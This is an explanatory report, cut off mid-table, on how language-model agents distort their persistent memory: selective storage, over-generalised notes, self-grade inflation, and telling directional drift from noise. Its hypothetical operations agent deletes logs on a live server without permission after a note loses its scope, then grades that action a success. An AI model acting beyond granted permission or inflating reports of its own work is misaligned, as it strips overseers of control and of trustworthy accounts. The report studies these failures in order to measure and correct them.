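# How language-model agents distort the records they keep of their own experience

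## How a language-model agent records its own experience

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps. At each step the model picks an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reads the result before picking the next. Many agents also keep a store of text that outlasts a single session. They write notes in it about what they did and read them before later tasks. Builders usually call this store the agent's memory. This report calls it the agent's *record*, which includes everything the agent has stored about its past, in any form.

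An agent can distort its records by keeping some events and dropping others, turning one episode into a general rule, writing down things that never happened, or losing detail each time it rewrites its notes. Because the agent reads its notes before it acts, these errors affect what it does. It is hard to know whether they push its behaviour consistently in one direction, which would amount to a change in what the agent favours, or only make its behaviour more variable.

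### Why an agent needs a record

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and using the model after release normally doesn't change them. Apart from its weights, the model has only its context window, the limited text it can process at one time. That text is gone when a session ends, and the next session starts from the same weights. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026), a survey of agent memory, traces recurring reasoning errors to this "statelessness". *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that, without memory, retries on Monday the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts every session with a fresh context window. It carries knowledge between sessions in files of instructions that the user writes and files of notes that Claude writes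 from the user's corrections and preferences.

A hypothetical operations agent at a mid-sized company restarts services, installs updates, frees disk space and answers requests from staff. It keeps notes in separate files for tools, users and permissions. The tools file includes a note that the deployment script hangs during the nightly backup, and the users file includes a note that the head of billing wants a warning before any restart. According to the permissions file, the database administrator allowed the agent on 3 March to delete old logs on the test server without asking first. This arrangement is ordinary. The *Agent workspace* page for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people host themselves, lists separate files for operating rules, the user and local tools.

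### The loop of acting, writing and reading

Du puts the whole cycle into two equations, one for the action and one for the new record:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t,\ x_t,\ a_t,\ o_t,\ r_t)$$

The subscript $t$ counts steps. The input $x_t$ is what the agent has just received, such as a request or a tool's output. $M_t$ is the current record, and the retrieval function $\mathcal{R}$ selects the parts of it that are relevant to $x_t$. (A common method turns each note into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and returns the notes whose lists are closest to the input's.) The agent's current goals are $g_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with weights $\theta$; it takes the input, the retrieved notes and the goals, and produces the action $a_t$. In the second equation, $o_t$ is what the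 environment returns, $r_t$ is any signal of success or failure, and the update function $\mathcal{U}$ turns the old record into the new one. The weights $\theta$ have no time index because they don't change from step to step, so anything the agent learns while running, it learns through $M$.

Suppose someone asks the operations agent to free space on the test server. Retrieval returns the 3 March entry, and the model reads it with the request and deletes the old logs. The server reports 40 gigabytes free, a check marks the task as done, and the agent writes a new entry that doesn't name the server: "Freed 40 GB by deleting old logs, no need to ask." The next time a disk fills up, retrieval can return this entry as well as the older one.

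$\mathcal{U}$ often changes existing notes as well as adding new ones. Du notes that in a well-designed system it summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes. Because the agent's decisions determine what it writes, and its notes shape its next decisions, one bad entry can contaminate the store for many steps. A correct note has no effect if the agent never retrieves it.

Control over $\mathcal{U}$ varies between systems. Some follow fixed rules, such as summarising after a set number of turns. Others give the model tools for saving and searching notes and let it choose how to use them, and a few newer ones use reinforcement learning to train the model to manage its memory. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes many forms of agent-managed memory, including the memory files of current coding agents. When the model manages its own memory, the system that took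 an action also decides how to record it.

### Ways of writing

The simplest method is to append the raw transcript, the unedited log of what the agent saw, did and was told. Luo and colleagues call this stage storage and define it by a one-to-one match between entries and actual runs. Nothing is lost when the record is written. But transcripts are long and mostly irrelevant to the next task, so designers have mostly moved to notes, which the agent writes about an episode for use in later sessions.

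*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential way for an agent to record its experience. An actor attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a third component reads the transcript and the score, then writes a short note on what went wrong and what to try instead. The actor reads the note and tries again. The evaluator can be very crude. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, one version called for a note whenever the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of trials with this rule. On a set of reasoning questions, the agent scored 8 percentage points higher when it had a written note as well as its latest transcript than when it had the transcript alone, which is fair evidence for keeping notes and not just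 logs.

Reflexion writes reflections only after failed attempts, because the loop stops once the evaluator accepts one. It usually keeps only one to three reflections. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a recent version that writes a note when the score is zero and stores at most three. In the original experiments, recording only failures probably did little harm, because the notes served retries of the same task. It could do more harm in a store that lasts for months. An operations agent that kept records this way would have an entry for the deployment that hung and none for the fifty that went through.

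In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) made the opposite selection. Their agent worked through a stream of web tasks while a language model judged each attempt. The agent turned attempts judged successful into reusable routines and stored nothing from the rest. It succeeded on 35.5% of tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier autonomous agent. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the design has no way to draw lessons from failures or recoveries. The design also deliberately removes particulars. The model is instructed to replace "dry cat food" with "{product-name}" so that the routine will fit other purchases. This is sensible for shopping, but the same operation would turn the entry of 3 March into "delete old logs on {server-name}", losing the fact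 that the permission covered only the test server.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses both successes and failures. After each task, a language model labels the attempt as a success or a failure without access to the right answer. This label is a self-grade, the agent's own judgement of how the episode went. The system then draws strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and stores each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of content. On WebArena's shopping tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with failures included. Giving failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, so adding failures doesn't always help a design that expects successes. The self-grades were right 72.7% of the time, so more than a quarter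 of episodes entered the store under the wrong label. In the paper's simulations, varying the grader's accuracy between 70% and 90% made little difference to the overall success rate.

A self-grade suits tasks with a clear end. *Generative Agents* (2023), which put 25 simulated characters in a small town, needed something for a life with no pass mark. Every observation goes into a running stream, and the language model rates it from 1 (purely mundane) to 10 (extremely poignant). Cleaning up the room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Retrieval then ranks entries by

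$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

with each term scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day, the character reflects. The model reads the latest 100 entries, poses three questions about them, retrieves the entries that bear on each and writes down general insights, citing its evidence by number. Asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, a character called Klaus first chose the neighbour he passed most often. After reflection he chose Maria, because the system had inferred that both of them cared about research.

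These insights go back into the same stream as the observations, and later reflections can build on them. A claim may therefore rest on other claims, several levels removed from anything the character saw. In principle, the citations make it possible to check such a claim by tracing it back to the observations.

The most thorough method is consolidation, which rewrites stored notes or transcripts into fewer, more general ones. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced a commercial version, called "dreaming", on 6 May 2026. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and curates the memories. *Claude Managed Agents*, a third-party guide, adds that the job runs between sessions and produces a new store without duplicates, contradictions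 or outdated facts, while leaving the old store untouched. Anyone who suspects a loss can therefore compare the two versions. Repeated consolidation has its own failures, which build up from one rewrite to the next.

### How closely agents follow the record

This matters because agents rely on their notes. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how closely three agents follow theirs. One agent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plots the path of a self-driving car, and one sorts network traffic by type of attack. For each new task, the agent retrieves between one and four similar past cases to use as examples, and afterwards it may store the new case. Xiong and colleagues compared three rules for storing cases: keep everything, keep what a lenient grader (a language model) accepts, or keep what a strict grader accepts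 after comparing it with the known right answer.

When a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output. Researchers call this experience-following. It appeared with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the driving task. This correlation alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because similar tasks call for similar answers anyway.

In a second comparison, which comes closer to isolating the record's effect, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved cases but replaced its own stored answers with correct ones. Performance differed at once. Under the keep-everything rule and the lenient grader, the performance gap between the agent's own record and the corrected one widened over successive tasks, because flawed answers served as models for new answers, which the agent then stored too. With the strict grader the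 gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own record than with the corrected one. Adding random noise to the starting examples lowered performance within 500 tasks, even when the agent stored nothing new.

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting any case that the agent had used repeatedly with poor average results, relying on the same grader to judge those results. The figures are success or accuracy rates in per cent:

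| Agent | Lenient grader | Lenient, with deletion | Strict grader | Strict, with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 31.35 | 32.04 | 38.89 | 42.65 |
| Driving | 37.04 | 34.02 | 50.94 | 51.81 |
| Network traffic | 60.67 | 53.08 | 63.33 | 67.67 |

Cleaning up the record helped all three agents when the grader was good, but it hurt two of them when the grader was poor, because useful cases were thrown out. This is a problem for deployed agents, which rarely have the right answer to compare with. It also seems to conflict with ReasoningBank's tolerance for bad grades, though the two systems store different things. A wrong label may do less harm to a general strategy than to a worked example that the agent copies closely.

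All of these measure task performance. They show that errors in a record spread, at least where the agent imitates stored solutions, but a driving agent that strays further from the ideal path hasn't come to prefer doing so.

### Beliefs, procedures and values

A record can change an agent's beliefs about the world, its procedures for getting things done, or its values, meaning lasting patterns in what it favours across situations. For the operations agent, "the deployment script hangs during the backup" is a belief, and "check that the backup has finished, then deploy" is a procedure. A tendency to put finishing the job ahead of asking permission, whatever the job, would be a value. Du's scheme has categories for general facts (semantic memory), reusable skills (procedural memory) and single events (episodic memory), but no separate category for values.

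In practice, all of them can be stored side by side as text. OpenClaw keeps persona, tone and boundaries in a file called SOUL.md. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Bau Lab, which runs such agents, describes the file's contents as personality, values and communication style. The agent reads it at the start of every session. The same workspace also holds MEMORY.md, a long-term memory that condenses the daily notes, according to NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*.

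The permission recorded on 3 March is a belief about what the administrator allowed and where. It looks like a rule, but it doesn't enforce anything. Anthropic's documentation states that Claude treats its memory files as context, not as enforced configuration, and advises users who want to block an action outright to use a separate mechanism. A written permission of this kind works only by influencing the model, so an error in it can lead directly to an action that nobody allowed.

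If the operations agent's entry loses the words "test server", the agent may delete logs on the live server without asking. It may do this because it wrongly believes it has permission, or because it has stopped caring about permission. If it goes back to asking once someone corrects the entry, the cause was the wrong belief. A change in values is the better explanation if the agent also restarts billing without the warning and skips backups before updates, and keeps doing so after every relevant note is accurate. Tests on unrelated tasks are needed to tell whether its values have changed.

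If an agent's stored routine left out the step of asking for permission, and the agent retrieved that routine for half its work, it would behave much like an agent that was indifferent to permission. The faulty routine would be far easier to fix than the indifference, because deleting it should end the behaviour.

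## How to tell a directional distortion from random error

A single faulty note is weak evidence that an agent's errors tend in one direction. After one disk clean-up, the operations agent might write "no need to ask", and after the next, "always ask first", when the administrator had said neither. Errors in both directions roughly cancel out, but if most of them favour "no need to ask", they add up. The two kinds of agent would look much the same on any given day, so telling them apart takes a long run of notes.

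### Drift and noise

Take a disposition that someone can measure, such as how readily the agent acts without permission in a fixed set of test situations. Suppose each write to the record moves this measure by $b$ on average, with a random spread (a standard deviation) of $s$ around that average. After $n$ writes,

$$\text{expected shift} = nb \qquad\qquad \text{spread} = s\sqrt{n}$$

Suppose each write shifts the record by an average of $b$ and adds an independent random error with standard deviation $s$. After $n$ writes, the total shift is $nb$. The spread grows more slowly because the random errors partly cancel. Their variances add up to $ns^2$, so the spread is $s\sqrt{n}$. The shift and the spread are equal when $n = (s/b)^2$.

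Suppose, for illustration, that $b = 0.02$ and $s = 0.10$, so the average push is a fifth as large as the noise in a single write.

| Writes | Expected shift | Spread | Agents that end above their starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 74% |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 84% |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 98% |

(The last column is based on a normal distribution for the total error.) A probability can't rise by 2.0, so the measure must have no upper or lower limit, as with the log-odds $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If an agent skips asking permission in 10% of test situations, a shift of 2.0 on that scale raises the rate to 45%.

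The push can make up most of a record's error after many writes, even though it is easy to dismiss in a single write, where nearly all the error is noise. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of language models into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which differs from one attempt to the next. The study used at least 30 attempts per question. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This is a good reason to take random error seriously when a long-running agent goes wrong. But the study measured separate attempts at a task, whereas a record carries errors forward. In the example, the study's measure, variance divided by the sum of variance and squared bias, is 96% for one write, 50% for 25 writes and 20% for 100 writes.

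Palaeontologists also have to tell directional change from random variation when they study how a trait such as body size evolved. Gene Hunt modelled a fossil series as a random walk in which the mean step sets the direction and the variance of the steps sets how much the trait fluctuates. Under this definition, change is directional if the steps tend to go one way, even if they are small, but not if they are large and cancel out. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, report that when Hunt fitted competing models to 251 fossil trait sequences, the directional model had the best support in only 5%.

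A series can also appear to trend in the wrong direction. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, simulated a walk with a mean step of 0.1 and a step variance of 10, and showed two runs that appear to trend in opposite directions. Over 1,000 steps this walk has an expected shift of 100 and a spread of 100, the same ratio as the operations agent's after 25 writes. About one run in six would end below its starting point even though the average step is upward, so the history of one agent is not enough to establish the direction of a distortion.

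### When the assumptions fail

The arithmetic assumes that errors in different writes are independent, that the measure has no ceiling, and that nothing corrects the record. All three assumptions are doubtful for an agent that rereads its own notes.

Errors stop being independent when one bad note influences the next. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives it as $1 + \rho(n-1)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two errors. Even $\rho = 0.1$ multiplies the variance of 100 writes by 10.9, so the spread rises from 1.0 to 3.3 and exceeds the shift of 2.0. Waiting for more writes barely helps, because the ratio of shift to spread levels off at $b/(s\sqrt{\rho})$, about 0.63. Each agent has picked up a persistent error of its own, which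 averages out over more agents but not over more writes.

A test can miss a directional distortion, or appear to show one that isn't there, when the agent's behaviour starts at an extreme. An agent that already skips permission every time can't show a further shift in that direction. If it always asks, random errors can only make it ask less often, which looks like a directional distortion. Test situations in which the agent initially asks about half the time largely avoid both problems.

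If something corrects the record, the shift eventually stops growing. Suppose each write adds a shift of $b$ but also removes a fraction $k$ of the accumulated shift, because the agent rechecks a fact or a user objects. The shift then settles at $b/k$. With $k = 0.1$, it settles at 0.2, against a spread of about 0.23, so it can't be distinguished from noise in a single agent. With $k = 0.01$, it approaches 2.0, against a spread of about 0.7.

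Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found this kind of levelling off within conversations. They measured how far a model's predicted word probabilities departed from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, and regressed the change at each turn on the current level. A negative slope suggests that something pulls the model back, and drift levels off where the fitted line crosses zero. For LLaMA-3.1-8B that level was 20.4, and reminders of the user's goal lowered it to 17.6 but didn't eliminate the drift. The slope is weaker evidence of a pull than it seems, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one even when nothing is pulling the model back.

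A positive slope in a plot of each agent's change against its starting point would be more worrying. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this slope to test how models reason. A rational reasoner can't predict which way new evidence will move its beliefs, because if it could, it would already have moved them. If a model's earlier beliefs predict its updates, the error is systematic. In agents' records, cautious agents could grow more cautious and bold ones bolder. The average shift would be near zero, but the plot would reveal the pattern.

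### What a lasting push requires

A record can push an agent lastingly in one direction only if the errors made in writing it do not average to zero, the record affects what the agent does, and later evidence does not correct the errors.

Errors in agents' records can lower average performance without pushing the agents' behavior in a common direction. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents learned to build towers and throw objects, and kept memory files of what they had learned. Some agents with 30 hours of experience did worse than agents with none. One of them had recorded that it must build towers by throwing blocks rather than placing them, and its score rose when the researchers erased every mention of this belief. Different agents recorded different false beliefs, and some recorded none.

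The evidence on whether agents' notes affect their behavior is mixed. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tampered with the stored experience of agents built on 13 models, in nine environments. Removing or replacing raw transcripts badly hurt performance on most tasks. Corrupting the condensed notes, swapping in irrelevant ones or replacing them with strings of symbols often changed little. This was true even in ReasoningBank, where condensed notes are the only stored experience the agent has. Removing the notes from ReasoningBank did lower success, so the agents seem to have benefited from having notes without relying much on their content.

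*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) suggests the opposite. Its experiment varied only the memory given to a reader. Depending on the model, the failure rate was 84 to 93 percentage points higher with a distorted memory than with a correct one. Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A capable model can often do without general advice, but it can't reconstruct a particular fact that exists only in its memory. If so, an error in the operations agent's note about the deployment script matters less than an error in its record of the permission of 3 March, because the agent can inspect the script but may have no other source for what the administrator said.

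The same two notes differ in how easily later evidence would correct them. If the agent wrongly records that the deployment script is safe to run during the backup, the script will hang and the agent will have a reason to change the note. If it wrongly records that it may delete logs anywhere, the deletion will succeed without an error message, and the agent may record it as another success.

### An experiment that measures direction

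To measure $b$, an experimenter has to hold everything fixed except the writing. The raw transcripts should be the same for every agent and balanced, so that accurate notes would leave the disposition where it was. For the operations agent, that could mean as many episodes in which the administrator refuses permission as episodes in which the administrator grants it. The model writes its own note on each transcript. Fresh sessions of the same model then face the test situations, each with different material:

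| What the fresh session receives | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| No memory | The model's starting disposition |
| The raw transcript | The effect of the events themselves |
| The model's own note | The effect of the events and of the writing |
| An irrelevant note | The effect of having any note at all |
| A note from the same task with the opposite outcome | How far the effect depends on the outcome |

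The most important comparison is between the model's own note and the transcript. If both have the same effect on the agent, the agent is reacting to what happened, and writing the note has had no additional effect.

A test needs an irrelevant note as a control because any extra text can change what a model does. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether personal details in memory spoil the settings an agent chooses for unrelated tool calls. In every model tested, biased memories often spoiled the settings that mattered, while neutral ones seldom did. The study counts as drift only the excess over the rate with neutral memories.

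Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, ran much of this design for a single note. Each of 256 synthetic worlds was a recurring task with two tools, one more reliable than the other. In a scripted run, an agent used one of them and either succeeded or failed by chance, and a model wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model saw both tools' full track records, the result of the last run and one memory item, and then chose a tool. Let $Y$ be the share of sessions that chose the worse tool. When the scripted run had used the better one, the main measure was

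$$(Y_{\text{failure, lesson}} - Y_{\text{success, lesson}}) - (Y_{\text{failure, irrelevant}} - Y_{\text{success, irrelevant}})$$

The first bracket gives the effect of learning about a failure rather than a success on sessions that also have the matching lesson. The second gives the same effect on sessions that have an irrelevant note instead. Subtracting the second from the first leaves what the lesson adds. Lessons from chance failures pushed sessions towards the worse tool, while lessons from successes did not. Each session read only one lesson, once, so the experiment can't show whether these effects accumulate.

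To tell a directional distortion from random error, the writes have to form a chain. The model reads its current record and the next fixed transcript, updates the record and passes it to a fresh session, which does the same. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) used chains of language-model agents in worlds with known rules, so each message could be checked against the truth. It followed an experiment in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games and each player left a message for the next. Theoretical models of such chains predict that the content drifts towards what the readers already expect, so all chains from one language model could drift in the same direction.

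With the numbers used earlier, a chain of 10 writes has an expected shift of 0.20 and a spread of 0.32, which is too noisy to judge alone. The average of 40 independent chains has the same expected shift, but its standard error is only $0.32/\sqrt{40} = 0.05$. The z-score, which is the shift divided by its standard error, is therefore 4. For $m$ chains of $n$ writes,

$$z = \frac{b}{s}\sqrt{nm} = 0.2 \times \sqrt{400} = 4$$

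Chance alone would produce a z-score this far from zero about once in 16,000 experiments. A single chain of 400 writes would give the same z-score if its errors were independent. But if errors within a chain have a correlation of 0.1, the z-score falls to 2.9 for the 40 short chains and to 0.6 for the single long one.

The analysis should therefore treat each chain, not each write, as one observation. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, standard errors that allowed for the grouping were three times the naive ones. A correction of that size would reduce a z-score of 4 to 1.3. Miller also recommends comparing matched pairs, which here means using the same transcripts in every condition. A z-score of 4 calculated against a known baseline would fall to 2.8 if the baseline came from a comparison group whose chains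 varied just as much. A correlation of 0.5 between matched chains would bring it back to 4.

Miller also advises against turning off the randomness in the model's output to get cleaner measurements. With the randomness off, an agent that asks permission in 55% of samples would ask every time, and a small shift, to 45%, would look like a complete reversal.

The measure also needs a sign, because random wandering increases distance from the starting point just as a steady push does. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) reports signed changes in personality scores for groups of cloned agents that interact. In one scenario extraversion and neuroticism rose in all eight runs, and in another agreeableness and openness fell in all eight. For a trait chosen in advance, the probability of all eight runs moving the same way by chance is 1 in 128.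 The traits differed between scenarios, though, which suggests the push came at least partly from the situation. Agents that influence one another aren't independent, so each run counts as one data point however many agents it contains.

To show that nothing has shifted, researchers need to decide in advance how small a change counts as no shift. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined long coding sessions in which software had compacted the context, replacing earlier material with a shorter version. Over 169 compactions, the model's measured persona changed by −0.03 on average, within a preset margin of ±0.08. This is good evidence that one compaction does little, but much weaker evidence about a hundred in a row. An average shift of 0.02 per compaction would also fall within the margin, yet over a hundred compactions it would add up to 2.0 if nothing corrected it.

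### Why notes written by researchers can mislead

Researchers often write an agent's history themselves because it takes fewer resources and lets them control the content. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the results. Their agents completed a task with a calendar or task-list service, then had to do a similar task after the service changed without notice. In one case, the service renamed the field for event invitees from "attendees" to "guests". It still accepted requests in the old form, but it ignored the old field and stored an event with no participants.

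Some agents had done the first task themselves. Others received a history written by the researchers, in which the agent makes a correct request, reads back the stored result and confirms it. The researchers also tried the same history without the reading-back step. Results on the second task, over six models and five kinds of change, were:

| Source of the earlier history | Success after the change | Runs that read back the result |
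|---|---|---|
| The agent's own task | 46% | 30% |
| Written by researchers, with reading back | 88% | 84% |
| Written by researchers, without reading back | 58% | 17% |

The agents copied the check along with the request. In one set of runs, 94 of the 97 that used the old form and then read back the result succeeded, compared with 1 of the 184 that didn't read it back. Xu and colleagues define the harm from out-of-date experience as the success rate with valid experience minus the rate with out-of-date experience. This harm was 0.54 with the agents' own histories and 0.11 with the careful hand-written one, so a study that used only the hand-written history would have found about a fifth of the harm caused by the agents' own.

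Removing the reading-back step accounts for 30 points of the 42-point gap between agents with the careful history and agents with their own. It does not explain the other 12. Agents with the shorter hand-written history checked less often than agents with their own history, but still succeeded more often.

A researcher who writes the operations agent's notes would probably keep the words "test server" in the 3 March permission. The experiment would then show how the agent acts on an accurate note, but not whether the agent would have written one itself. If the notes also contain good habits, the agent may copy them and correct errors it would otherwise have missed.

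*SkillsBench* (2026) found a similar gap for skills, which are packages of instructions an agent can consult. With three combinations of model and agent software, curated skills raised success by 18 to 25 percentage points compared with no skills, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered it by 8 to 12 points. The agents wrote their skills before attempting the tasks, so the comparison concerns their writing in general more than their memory of events.

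Notes written by researchers can also make a problem look larger than it is. The benchmark's designers wrote the biased memories in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. The large effects of those memories show how an agent reacts to such notes, but they don't show how often it would write them itself.

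## Keeping what looked like success

Most of an agent's episodes end without anyone telling it whether it did well, so what counts as a success often depends on the grade it gives itself. If the operations agent deletes old logs on the live server without asking and the disk check passes, it will probably give itself a good grade.

That grade can determine whether the episode stays in the record, how often later sessions retrieve it, and how far the model trusts it. Agent Workflow Memory keeps only the attempts that a model judges successful. Liao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemQ*, use scores to steer retrieval. Each note $m$ carries a learned value $Q(m)$, and the system ranks notes for a task $s$ by

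$$\text{score}(s, m) = w_s \cdot \text{sim}(s, m) + w_q \cdot Q(m)$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the similarity between note and task, and the two weights set the balance. A new note starts with the average value of the notes that the agent had retrieved for the task. MemQ takes its rewards from the test environment, so something outside the model anchors the scores. With self-grades in their place, a note that the model wrongly rated highly would pass its score on to new notes before anyone had tried them.

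### Why bad episodes get good grades

The fullest account of this problem comes from Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*. Let $r_i$ be the grade that the model gives episode $i$ when it stores it, and $U_i$ the episode's true worth, which the agent doesn't know. The bias is the difference:

$$b_i = r_i - U_i$$

(Here $b$ is an error in a grade, not the average push per write, as in the previous section.) To measure $b$, Asadolahi and colleagues had three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers, then checked the grades against the truth. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The method of determining the truth differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

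A model tends to mark its own mistakes as correct because it grades them using the same beliefs that produced them. If it believes that a treaty dates from 1848, it will answer 1848 and probably agree when asked whether 1848 is right. The operations agent may have deleted the logs because it took the permission of 3 March to cover every server. If so, the deletion will also look authorised when the agent grades it.

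Some of the inflation is just arithmetic, though. When grades and true worth are both either 0 or 1, a grader can only err by scoring a wrong episode too high or a correct one too low. Any grader that sometimes passes wrong episodes will therefore over-score them on average, so a positive average bias among wrong episodes is little evidence that the grader tends to over-score overall. It matters more whether the wrong episodes that pass have something in common, and whether the agent relies on them more as a result.

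### From a wrong grade to a wrong action

An episode's influence is the probability that the agent retrieves it, multiplied by the weight the agent then gives it. An inflated grade can raise either one.

For retrieval, suppose the system picks episodes with probability proportional to $e^{Q_i/T}$, where $Q_i$ is the stored score. The temperature $T$ sets how much scores matter: at a low temperature the system almost always picks the top-scoring episodes, and at a high one it nearly ignores scores. Take a store with $W$ wrong episodes and $R$ correct ones. With honest scores of 0 and 1, each wrong episode has a weight of 1 and each correct one $e^{1/T}$, so wrong episodes make up $W/(W + Re^{1/T})$ of retrievals. If the grader gives every wrong episode a score of $b$ instead of 0, its weight rises to $e^{b/T}$. Dividing the new share by the old one gives the amplification:

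$$A_{\text{ret}} = \frac{e^{b/T}\,(W + R\,e^{1/T})}{W e^{b/T} + R\,e^{1/T}} \le e^{b/T}$$

Suppose there are 10 wrong episodes and 90 correct ones, with $b = 0.8$ and $T = 0.5$. The correct episodes have a total weight of $90 \times e^{2} = 665$. With accurate scores, the wrong ones have a total weight of 10 and make up $10/675$, or 1.5%, of retrievals. With inflated scores, each wrong episode has a weight of $e^{1.6} = 4.95$, so their share is $49.5/714.5$, or 6.9%. Inflation thus multiplies their share by 4.7, close to the upper limit of 4.95.

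But 6.9% is still less than the 10% that retrieval would return if it ignored scores. Full inflation, with $b = 1$, only raises the share to 10%. In this model, bad grading can remove the benefit of grading, but it never makes a wrong episode more likely to be retrieved than a correct one. That would happen only if the grader scored some wrong episodes higher than correct ones, such as a quick job done without permission higher than a slow one done with it.

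Inflated grades can also lead the model to trust wrong episodes more. Many systems retrieve by similarity alone but show the model each episode's grade. If $\tau(Q)$ is the weight the model gives to an episode with score $Q$, inflation multiplies the influence of a wrong episode by $\tau(b)/\tau(0)$. A model that relies twice as heavily on episodes marked as successes would double the influence of every failure marked as a success. If a system uses grades both to retrieve episodes and to weight them, the two factors multiply, which would give 9.4 in the example.

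### A test on database queries

To see whether this harms a working agent, Asadolahi and colleagues used BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. For each question the agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes, planned with them, wrote a query, graded the result and stored the episode. Retrieval ignored the grades, so they could only act through trust. The percentages of correct answers were:

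| Agent | First task order | Second task order | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Self-graded memory, suspect grades lowered | 55.7 | 58.1 | 56.9 |

The third agent lowered an episode's grade if the query crashed, timed out or gave different results when run twice. It also lowered the grade if the query returned nothing when the question called for an answer, or if the query searched for a name that wasn't in the question, which suggests the model had copied the name from another episode. These checks needed no answer key. About 90% of the episodes they flagged were wrong, compared with 46% of all episodes.

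The last two agents differed only in their stored grades, so the 2.9-point gap between them is good evidence that self-grades had been misleading the agent. The size of the gap is less certain, because it was 1.9 points with one task order and 3.9 with the other. Self-graded memory was still better than no memory.

The same runs show how errors build up. When none of the retrieved episodes was a failure marked as a success, the agent got 32% of questions wrong. Its error rate rose by about 0.38 percentage points for each percentage point of such episodes among those retrieved. The grader passed 76% of wrong episodes and 90% of correct ones. If $e$ is the agent's error rate, the share of newly trusted episodes that are wrong is

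$$q = \frac{0.76\,e}{0.76\,e + 0.90\,(1 - e)}$$

Without feedback from the record, $e$ stays at 0.32 and $q$ is 28%. With feedback, wrong episodes cause more errors, some of which enter the record as successes, and $q$ settles at 45%. The observed share was 42%. So the distortion grew and then levelled off, as it would if something partly corrected it.

The 0.38 comes from an association, and questions with bad precedents may simply be harder. The link held among simple, moderate and challenging questions taken separately, but those bands are broad. (Studies of experience-following have the same weakness.)

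### Does a checker have to be independent?

The obvious remedy is to have something else check the grades. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that this works only if the checker's errors are independent of the agent's, and they support the claim with a derivation. Suppose the system moves every grade a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the checker's verdict. Split the checker's error into $\beta b + \eta$, where $\beta$ measures how far it repeats the agent's bias and $\eta$ is unrelated to that bias. The variance of the remaining bias is

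$$\text{Var}(b') = \big(1 - \alpha(1 - \beta)\big)^2\, \text{Var}(b) + \alpha^2\, \text{Var}(\eta)$$

If $\beta$ is 1 or more, the correction can't reduce the variance and usually increases it. But a checker that repeats half of the agent's bias and makes no other errors ($\beta = 0.5$, $\eta = 0$) would remove three quarters of the variance at $\alpha = 1$. The derivation therefore rules out a checker that fully reproduces the agent's errors, but not one that shares only some of them.

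The experiments also support this. Several checkers re-graded Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, and the system lowered the grades each checker disputed. Before any correction, the stored grades correlated at 0.22 with the truth.

| Checker | Correlation of its errors with the agent's | Correlation of its verdicts with the truth | Change in the grades' correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
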